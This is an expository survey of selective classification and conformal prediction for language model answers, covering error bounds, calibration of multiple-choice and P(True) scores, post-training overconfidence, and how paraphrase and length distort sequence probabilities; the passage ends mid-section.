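# Selective classification and distribution-free uncertainty for free-form language model answers

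## Selective classification and conformal prediction with fixed answers

Selective classification is prediction by a system that may decline to answer when its confidence is low. Research on it goes back to work in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters, and researchers now apply it to language models. A related method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one with a stated probability. Both can be distribution-free, meaning that their error limits hold whatever the distribution of the data, provided that the labelled questions used to set them up come from the same source as the questions they are later used on. Both methods are well understood when the possible answers form a fixed list, but free text is harder to handle.

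An examiner can ask a language model "What is the capital of Australia?" with four options (A Sydney, B Canberra, C Melbourne, D Perth) and request a letter. If the model assigns B a probability of 0.90, that probability is a natural measure of confidence in the answer. For many models, such probabilities on lettered questions are close to the actual rate of correct answers. Without the options, the model might write "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", or "Canberra, not Sydney". All of these are right, but each has its own probability, so any one wording can have a low probability even if the model almost always gives Canberra as the answer.

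### Tokens and sequence probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the question and the tokens already written. In the notation of Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, a response y to a prompt x is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_k, and the model π supplies the probability of each token given those before it. The product of these is the sequence probability, the chance that the model writes exactly this response:

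π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_k | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1})

Suppose that "Canberra" takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.99, and that the model then ends its answer with probability 0.70. The sequence probability is 0.60 × 0.99 × 0.70, or about 0.42. No factor exceeds 1, so further tokens cannot raise the product. A multiple-choice question avoids this multiplication because the examiner reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D from a single step. If some probability has gone to other tokens, the examiner rescales the four so that they add up to 1.

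### The option to decline

A selective classifier consists of a predictor, which answers every question, and a selection rule, which determines whether the system gives that answer or declines. The rule usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this a dependent rejector because the rule uses the predictor's output. The paper also describes a separate filter that examines only the question. This filter suits questions that are unlike anything in the training data, but it is of little use for questions that look ordinary and that the predictor cannot answer reliably, which require a score from the predictor itself.

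Selective classification began in character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated recognizing badly printed characters as a problem in decision theory and looked, among other things, for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow published a second paper in 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, stated Chow's rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold t. The best value of t depends on the relative losses from an error and a rejection.

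Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a refusal a loss of c and a right answer a loss of 0. If the most likely class has probability w, answering has an expected loss of 1 − w, which is less than c exactly when w is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the value *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses as its illustration, the system should answer when w is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether w is 0.88 or 0.96.

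Hellman and Raviv also found a limit on how often such a system declines. On each question it declines, it would have erred with probability above 1 − t. If it had to answer everything, its error rate would therefore be at least (1 − t) times the share of questions it now declines. For example, if a system with a threshold of 0.8 would err on 10% of questions when forced to answer them all, it declines at most half of them.

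All of this assumes that the class probabilities are known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" and asked what a system can achieve from only a finite training sample. They studied the favourable case in which one of the candidate rules is always right. With finitely many candidates, the system can avoid all errors by answering only when every candidate that fits the training data agrees. The true rule is one of them, so an answer they agree on cannot be wrong, and the share of questions declined shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size. With infinitely many candidates, this approach does not work in general. Even for linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution on which any system that guarantees zero errors must decline every question.

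Later work has mostly accepted a small error rate instead of requiring none. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took a trained neural network and learned only the selection rule. The user sets the highest acceptable error rate, and the system answers as many questions as it can within that limit. This avoids having to specify costs, which are often hard to state (their example is the cost of disengaging an autopilot). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out the two formulations, one with costs and one with a limit on the error rate, as separate optimisation problems. Davidov and colleagues connect their work on abstention in language models to the second.

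### Three ways of counting

The answer rate of a selective classifier is the share of questions it answers. Its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Its overall error rate is the share of all questions, including those it declines, that it answers wrongly. This equals the answer rate multiplied by the selective risk. For example, if a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 600 and gets 30 of those wrong, its answer rate is 60%, its selective risk is 5% and its overall error rate is 3%.

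The overall error rate and the selective risk can differ widely. If the system had answered only 100 questions and got 30 wrong, the overall error rate would still be 3%, but the selective risk would be 30%. Raising the threshold never adds wrong answers, so it can't increase the overall error rate, but it can increase the selective risk because the answers it removes may be mostly right. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) say in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that controlling selective accuracy takes different techniques from ordinary conformal prediction because selective accuracy doesn't change monotonically with the threshold.

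Papers on selective classification call the answer rate "coverage". In conformal prediction, coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains a correct answer, and only that meaning applies below.

### Calibrated scores

A confidence score is calibrated if answers scored t are correct a fraction t of the time: of the answers with a score of 0.7, 70% are right. With such a score the choice of threshold is simple. Suppose the user will accept a selective risk of ε. Let the system answer only when the score S is at least 1 − ε. An answer scored t is wrong with probability 1 − t, and every answer given has t ≥ 1 − ε, so

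selective risk = E[1 − S | S ≥ 1 − ε] ≤ ε

This is Chow's threshold again, with ε in place of the penalty for declining. It is stricter than a limit on selective risk requires because it limits the chance of error on each answer separately. Selective risk is an average, so confident answers can make up for doubtful ones. If the limit is 10%, and half the answers given are scored 0.90 and half 0.98, the selective risk is 6%. The system could double the number of answers by adding ones scored 0.86, and the selective risk would be exactly 10%.

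Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.9 it answers nothing. How the score ranks the answers also matters. If it ranked every right answer above every wrong one, a model with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of questions without an error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall from this ideal into five parts: irreducible noise in the data, limited model capacity, ranking errors, small sample sizes, and a remainder for faulty implementation or changed conditions. Recalibration does little to reduce ranking errors because the usual method passes all scores through an increasing function, which changes their values but not their order. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which contains the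 same analysis, concludes that such a correction cannot reduce the shortfall. It can help a user set the threshold, but at any given answer rate the system answers the same questions as before. The supporting experiments used synthetic data and images.

### Certifying a threshold by counting errors

A threshold can carry a guarantee even if nobody knows whether the scores are calibrated. The user needs a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled questions kept apart from training. Fix a threshold, let the system answer the calibration questions that score above it, and suppose that it gives n answers of which k are wrong. If the questions are independent draws from one source and the true selective risk is r, then k follows a binomial distribution with n trials and error probability r. The upper bound is the value b at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

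Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of n. If the true risk were higher than b, so few errors would be even less likely. The true risk therefore exceeds the bound in at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

With no errors the sum has a single term, (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so b = 1 − δ^(1/n). For 0 errors in 100 answered questions and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.95%. One error raises it to 4.66%. To certify a selective risk of 1% at the same confidence, a user needs 299 answers with no errors. For a limit of 10%, fewer than 29 answers are not enough, even if all are correct. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit with multiple-choice questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They set separate thresholds by group and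 dropped any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples.

The bound applies to a threshold fixed in advance, but in practice the user wants to find the best one. Trying many thresholds on the same data makes it more likely that the bound fails for at least one of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore used a binary search, which tries only about log₂ m thresholds for a calibration set of m questions, and divided the permitted failure probability δ equally among the steps. With 5,000 questions, the search takes 13 steps, each with a permitted failure probability of δ/13.

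Angelopoulos and Bates instead scan from the strictest threshold downwards and stop as soon as the bound exceeds the limit. The scan can end at a threshold whose true selective risk is too high only if the bound fails at the first such threshold it reaches. This happens with probability at most δ, so δ does not need to be divided among the thresholds. The starting threshold must be chosen beforehand and must leave enough answers to certify, because at the very strictest thresholds only a handful remain and the scan would stop immediately.

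Both searches only need the score to rank answers, so it doesn't have to be a probability. A poor ranking reduces the share of questions answered without raising the error limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the highest class probability from VGG-16, an image classifier that was 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They allowed a failure probability of 0.001. For a selective risk limit of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. The answer rate rose to 84.7% for a limit of 2% and 96% for a limit of 5%. On the larger ImageNet collection, where an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five, they guaranteed a 2% error rate at an answer rate of almost 60%. The accuracy figures for these 2017 networks are of historical interest only, but the procedure is the same for any model that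 supplies a score.

### Split conformal prediction

When the system is unsure between Canberra and Sydney, conformal prediction instead returns both. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a question x with a fixed list of possible labels.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the label y fits the question x badly. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for y.
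2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of n calibration questions.
3. Sort these scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error limit.
4. For a new question, return every label whose score is at most q.

The set then contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) emphasise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this holds for any sample size and any model, however badly the model fits the data.

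The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The set contains the new question's unknown correct label exactly when that label's score is at most q, the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. If there are no ties and the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, this score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when all the scores are sorted together. It is at most q exactly when it takes one of the first k positions, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With ties, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound may not.

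With 99 calibration questions and an error limit of 10%, k = (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.15. For the question about Australia, where the model assigns 0.90 to Canberra, the set contains only Canberra. For a question on which the model assigns 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 to the four options, the set contains the first three. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new question. With 100 calibration questions, k is 91, and using the 90th score instead would give coverage of 90/101, slightly under 90%. With fewer than 9 calibration questions, k is larger than n, so no finite threshold is high enough and the system has to return every option.

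The quality of the model affects the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are pure noise, the sets become random selections of labels, large enough to reach the stated coverage but useless. The choice of score also matters. One minus the probability yields the smallest sets on average, but it tends to give too little coverage on hard kinds of question and too much on easy ones. An alternative, adaptive prediction sets, ranks the labels from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities, up to and including that of the correct label. In the four-option example just given, if the second option is correct, its score is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75.

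### What the guarantee averages over

The rank argument requires exchangeability rather than independence. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) defines exchangeability as a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering of the examples. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. So are 100 questions drawn at random without replacement from a fixed exam, with 99 used for calibration and one for the test, although they are not independent because no question can be drawn twice. If the user calibrates on geography and then asks about medicine, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank, so the proof fails. The proof also fails if the model has trained on the calibration questions, because their scores will then look better than those of new questions.

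Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all questions but can fail for a particular question or kind of question. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that always contain the right label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. A guarantee for every input would be much more valuable, but no method can provide a useful one without further assumptions.

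The coverage guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a user draws only one set and keeps its threshold. The long-run coverage of that threshold depends on which questions were in the set. When the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. In the worked case the parameters are 90 and 10, so the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. A little under half of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. With 1,000 calibration questions, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly that number.

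The binomial bound gives a different guarantee. It limits the probability of drawing a misleading calibration set, and for all other sets the error limit holds for the threshold actually in use. Campos and colleagues state both forms of guarantee. The first keeps the expected loss at or below β, where the expectation also runs over calibration sets. The second keeps the expected loss for the chosen threshold at or below β with probability at least 1 − δ. Conformal sets can also meet the second standard, but they have to be larger. With 99 calibration scores, a user who takes the 95th smallest instead of the 90th gets at least 90% coverage in about 97.5% of calibration draws. For a system that someone will calibrate once and then use for a year, the second form seems worth the larger sets.

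### A list of labels and a test of correctness

Step 4 of the conformal procedure checks every possible label. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this is nominally necessary for any kind of outcome, though for numerical predictions the result often simplifies to an interval that a formula can give directly. A question with four lettered options needs four comparisons. Free text has no such short list of options and no obvious formula. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Even if a computer could produce the set of sequences that pass the threshold, the set would be useless to a reader.

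The binomial bound needs no list of options, since it only counts wrong answers among those the system gave. With lettered options, an answer is correct if its letter matches the key, but with free text a person or a program must decide whether "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" agrees with a key that reads "Canberra". Every error rate that the bound certifies depends on such decisions. Conformal prediction depends on the key in a further way, because step 2 uses the score of the correct label. When several wordings are correct, the same question has several such scores, and the procedure does not specify which to use.

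## Multiple-choice questions and token probabilities

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is a widely cited test of whether the probability a model gives an answer's letter matches how often that answer is correct. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, tested four base models, which learn only to predict text. The models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests; MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; and three smaller sets. Each prompt gave the question, the options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer:".

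To measure calibration, they took the probability of the model's preferred option on each question, sorted these probabilities and divided them into ten bins with equal numbers of questions. If xᵢ is the average probability in bin i and yᵢ is the share of its answers that are right, the expected calibration error is

ECE = (1/10) × Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|

A bin with an average probability of 0.80 and 74% correct answers has a gap of 6 percentage points, and the ECE is the average of the ten gaps.

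The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench as a whole, and even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It was usually good with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and better with five (five-shot). Kadavath and colleagues plot both trends but give no table of values. Within BIG-Bench, they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration on a task, so a model could do badly on a task and still give usable probabilities.

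*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models should behave this way. If a model gives 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its training loss, and long training should make such an easy improvement.

### Conditions on the options

The letter's probability works as a confidence score when the model sees the options before answering, each option is a single token, and exactly one is correct. Kadavath and colleagues consider seeing the options crucial. They would not expect calibration otherwise, because the same answer can be phrased in different ways, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Single-token options also helped, as calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, where the model sees the options but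 has to write out the chosen one in full.

The method requires exactly one right option because it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If B and D are both right and the model gives each 0.5, its confidence is 0.5 even though either choice would be correct. If every option is wrong, the probabilities still add up to 1.

To test how far the results depend on comparing concrete options, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Most MMLU questions still had one right answer after this change, but accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on the new option was much worse than on the option it replaced. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and including twenty solved examples in the prompt did not fix this. The good calibration on ordinary questions therefore shows that the model can weigh listed answers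 against each other, but it is weak evidence that the model can judge a single answer on its own, which free text requires.

### What post-training changes

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, in which developers train a base model further to follow instructions and give responses people prefer. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested an RLHF version of their models and found it badly calibrated. They were not surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on the responses that receive the most reward.

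A temperature adjustment largely fixed this on three separate tests. It replaces each probability pᵢ by

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. Values above 1 flatten the distribution without changing which option comes first. With T = 2.5, the value they used on all three tests, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this could not undo.

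OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same pattern on part of MMLU, where the base model was highly calibrated and post-training reduced calibration significantly. On multiple-choice exam questions, however, the two versions were equally accurate on average.

The size of the problem differs between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of answers with a similar probability. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Recalibration reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on MMLU to 4.8%. But recalibration that uses only this probability gives all the answers tied at 1.0 the same new value, so no threshold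 can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect in up to 20 open-weight models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered about 25,000 multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. Most instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, with a few exceptions among Mistral's models. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence, where scores are too high on average. An overconfident model may still give its right answers higher scores than its wrong ones, whereas a fully polarized model gives nearly the same score to every answer it gives.

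Results for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, varied by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also put nearly all their probability on one letter. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models spread their probability more and were better calibrated. Neither size nor architecture explained the difference, so Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods caused it.

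Their results also show that the ECE can be misleading when nearly all scores are alike. In one case, scores with no meaningful relation to correctness had a lower ECE than scores that were clearly related to it.

They argue that temperature cannot repair polarization because the remaining differences between letters are mostly noise, but they did not run the experiment. Kadavath and colleagues' success with T = 2.5 shows that whether temperature helps can depend on the model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) develops a possible alternative that uses the base model as a reference for correcting its post-trained version.

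The damage also varies with how uncertainty is measured. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that many measures degraded significantly after instruction tuning. On one of its multiple-choice sets, though, every model had at least one measure with a calibration error of about 0.1 or less. The corresponding error for people was 0.21 to 0.23, with their uncertainty judged by response times or by how much their answers varied.

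### Conformal sets of letters

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied split conformal prediction to LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, on 16 MMLU subjects. For each question, they averaged the letter probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different solved example. The score was one minus the probability of the correct letter. They randomly split each subject's questions into halves for calibration and testing, and repeated this 100 times.

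The letter probabilities were already fairly well calibrated, with an ECE ranging from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing. At an error limit of 10%, the sets reached the target coverage of 90% in every subject, for example 91% in marketing and 94% in computer security.

The sets were often too large to be of much use. They contained an average of 2.4 of the four options in marketing, 3.6 in college chemistry and 3.7 in formal logic. Including each option at random with probability 0.9 would also give 90% coverage, with an average of 3.6 options. The sets in the hardest subjects were therefore almost uninformative, more because of the 2023 model than the method. Allowing a 20% error rate reduced the average in marketing to 1.6.

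Kumar and colleagues suggest using the size of the prediction set for selective classification. When LLaMA-13B's set held only one option, its answer was right much more often than usual, and in most subjects such sets had close to 90% coverage. The marginal guarantee does not ensure this result, because it puts no limit on the selective risk of a system that answers only when the set has one option.

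They also calibrated on one subject and tested on another. Thresholds calibrated on high school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics. The shortfall was smaller between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) instead asks the model the question again with only the options in the set. This can help if the shorter list is easier, but the model can't choose the right answer if the first step removed it.

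### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues extended the lettered format to free-form answers. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. They call the probability of "True" P(True). However long the proposed answer is, the second prompt lists two one-token options, one of which is right. The method still depends on the model's ability to judge whether an answer is true, which comparing listed options did not test.

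The first test used human-written answers, taking the right option and one random wrong option from each BIG-Bench question. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these, except that it was overconfident at the extremes.

The model's own answers were harder for it to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model tends to rate its own errors as plausible. Consistent with this, answers from smaller models were easier to classify. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%, although it was still noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Almost every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5, so a cutoff at that value would have rejected very few of them.

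Twenty solved examples made the scores reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped on short-answer tasks, but less on code and worked mathematics. Across five kinds of task, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before generating an answer, the probability of answering a question correctly, which they called P(IK), short for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were correct as the target. The resulting filter uses only the question as input, but it is fitted to a particular model's successes and failures.

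The test of P(IK) was how often it scored a question the model usually gets right above one the model usually gets wrong. This frequency, the AUROC, is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. After training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest model reached 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply a missing word in a passage. Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming to the training raised the LAMBADA figure to 0.853. P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho hall.

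The target can be misleading when a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) would look high.

Post-training also causes problems for P(True). Müller and colleagues tested it on 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Several models gave nearly every answer a score close to 1, and the scores had no meaningful relation to correctness. The share of agreeing answers among ten samples predicted correctness much better.

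The chat format may contribute to overconfidence in instruction-tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested these models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that these models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

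### Selecting answers or training the model to abstain

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) compared P(True) with two kinds of training on short factual questions, using Qwen3-14B. For a threshold τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ, and an abstention earned nothing. This is Chow's decision problem with a penalty of 1 − τ for abstaining, so the best policy is to answer when the probability of being right exceeds τ.

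Their baseline was a calibrated P(True) filter. They took the difference z between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" (the values it converts into probabilities) and estimated the probability of a right answer as 1/(1 + e^−(αz+β)), fitting α and β on 500 TriviaQA questions. The alternative was a learned selector, a small add-on to the model that they trained on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs labeled right or wrong. They calibrated its scores in the same way. The original model wrote the answers in both cases.

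The other approach trained the answering model itself with reinforcement learning, giving points for right answers and abstentions as above. Terven and colleagues tried four variants, each with three random seeds. The results below are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, except for selective risk, which is calculated from all the answers given, pooled together. The tests used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. All calibration used TriviaQA.

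| Method | TriviaQA answer rate | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA points per question | NQ-Open answer rate | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
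| Reinforcement learning, best variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |

On TriviaQA the selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and made fewer errors per answer. The difference was greatest at the threshold of 0.85, where the filter answered two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 20.9% of them and got 11.3% of those wrong. The improvement came from better ranking, with the AUROC rising from 0.779 to 0.852. Fitting the old P(True) score to the same 8,000 labels gave no gain.

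Reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across seeds, and none of the planned comparisons between variants showed a clear effect. One difficulty is that training compares several responses to the same question. If none of them abstains, changing τ shifts every reward by the same amount, and the comparison cancels the shift. The model then learns nothing from τ about when to abstain. Terven and colleagues do not conclude that the approach must fail, since they tried only a few recipes on a small budget.

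On NQ-Open, every method in the table scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The selector still ranked answers better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but its probabilities came from TriviaQA and were too high for the new questions. At the threshold of 0.65, where a calibrated score would keep selective risk below 35%, 45.7% of its answers counted as wrong.

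Some of those answers may have been right. The automatic grading accepted an answer only if it matched a reference answer after minor normalization. One person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and judged that the grading had wrongly rejected 40 of them. The sample was deliberately uneven, so this does not give an error rate for the whole test. The selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA after the corrections. However, the same matching rule had supplied the labels for training and calibration, so the selector's scores estimate the probability that an answer matches the wording of a reference, which can be lower than the probability that it is true.

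## How wording splits the probability of an answer

A language model's probabilities add up to 1 over all the strings it could write, so an answer with several good wordings has its probability split among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect, using "surface form" to mean a particular string of words rather than the idea it expresses. The paper's main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle", and most people would choose "Whirlpool bath". A model that is given the question without the options assigns much of its probability to "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which are good answers but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little of the remaining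 probability, so "Puddle" can score higher. Giving the model lettered options and having it answer with a letter avoids this problem.

Rewording an answer can change which option a model ranks higher. Holtzman and colleagues ask GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives the correct answer, "USA", a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

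### The probability of a meaning

The quantity that matters for confidence is the probability of the meaning. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, write it as a sum. If G is the set of all strings that express a given answer to question x, then

P(G | x) = Σ_{z ∈ G} P(z | x)

Each string z has to be a complete answer, including the marker that ends it. Otherwise the probability of "Canberra" would include the probability of "Canberra, not Sydney", and the sum would count the longer answer twice.

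In an invented example, a model is asked two questions. For the first, it assigns probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 to four wordings of the right answer. For the second, it assigns 0.55 to a single wording of a wrong answer. A system that answers only when the most probable string has a probability of at least 0.5 declines the first question and answers the second wrongly. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes it answer both. No threshold on the top string's probability can select only the right answer, and recalibration that keeps the order of the scores does not change this. Summing over the wordings of each answer gives 0.90 for the right answer and 0.55 for the wrong one, so a threshold of 0.6 on the sums selects only the right answer.

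Nobody can list every string in G, so adding up the probabilities of the wordings one can think of gives only a lower bound on the probability of G. It is also uncertain which strings belong in G. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases are often similar in meaning but not identical, that they carry different amounts of information, and that there is no theoretical reason for a model to give two of them similar probabilities. In the bath example, most bathtubs are not whirlpool baths, so "bathtub" is arguably a different correct answer, which is a separate problem from different wordings of the same answer.

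### Several different correct answers

Paraphrase is one of four reasons the probability of a free-text answer can be a poor guide to whether it is right. A question may also have several correct answers with different meanings, long answers have lower probabilities than short ones, and the model learns to predict text whether or not it is true.

Suppose an examiner asks a model for a prime number below 20. There are eight, and the model might give each of them a probability of 0.12. It would be right 96% of the time, although no single answer has a probability above 0.12. Combining "7" with "seven" hardly changes this, because the model divides the probability among different correct numbers as well as different wordings of each number.

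Now suppose the question is who won a prize, and the model gives eight people 0.12 each. The probabilities are the same as before, but at least seven of the eight answers are wrong. No calculation from these probabilities alone can distinguish the two cases. Someone has to supply a correctness rule, which specifies which answers count as right, and then add up the probabilities of the answers it accepts.

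### Length

A twenty-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a sequence probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, while a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 keeps that higher value. A threshold on sequence probability therefore tends to reject full sentences in favour of short answers.

The usual remedy is length normalization, which replaces the sequence probability by the average of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

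(1/k) × Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

The exponential of this average is a typical probability per token. It is 0.9 for the twenty-token answer, and would also be 0.9 for a shorter or longer answer with the same average.

Length normalization removes the direct penalty for length but leaves the other problems in place. In the example with four wordings, suppose every string has two tokens. Normalization then takes the square root of each probability, so the right answer's best wording scores 0.59 and the wrong answer still scores higher, at 0.74.

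Averaging can also hide a low probability on the token that gives the answer. In a twenty-token sentence, suppose nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the name that answers the question has 0.2. The sentence's normalized score is 0.91, slightly above that of a sentence whose tokens all have 0.9, although the name is probably wrong.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested whether normalization removes the effect of wording. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both had access to the same facts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the English model with 1 billion parameters scored 5.3 percentage points higher than the Spanish one when the answer options were ranked by raw probability. Length normalization, which divides by the number of tokens, widened the gap to 8.0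 points. The gap disappeared when the models wrote their own answers, although each scored only about 33%. The gap under raw probability therefore seems to come largely from the wording of the options.

### Predicting text and stating truth

Even a perfect sum over an answer's wordings would be a probability about text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish the calibration of such a sum from the calibration of individual tokens, which they consider not very meaningful when a fact has many wordings. For example, trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated for the next word but mostly produce gibberish.

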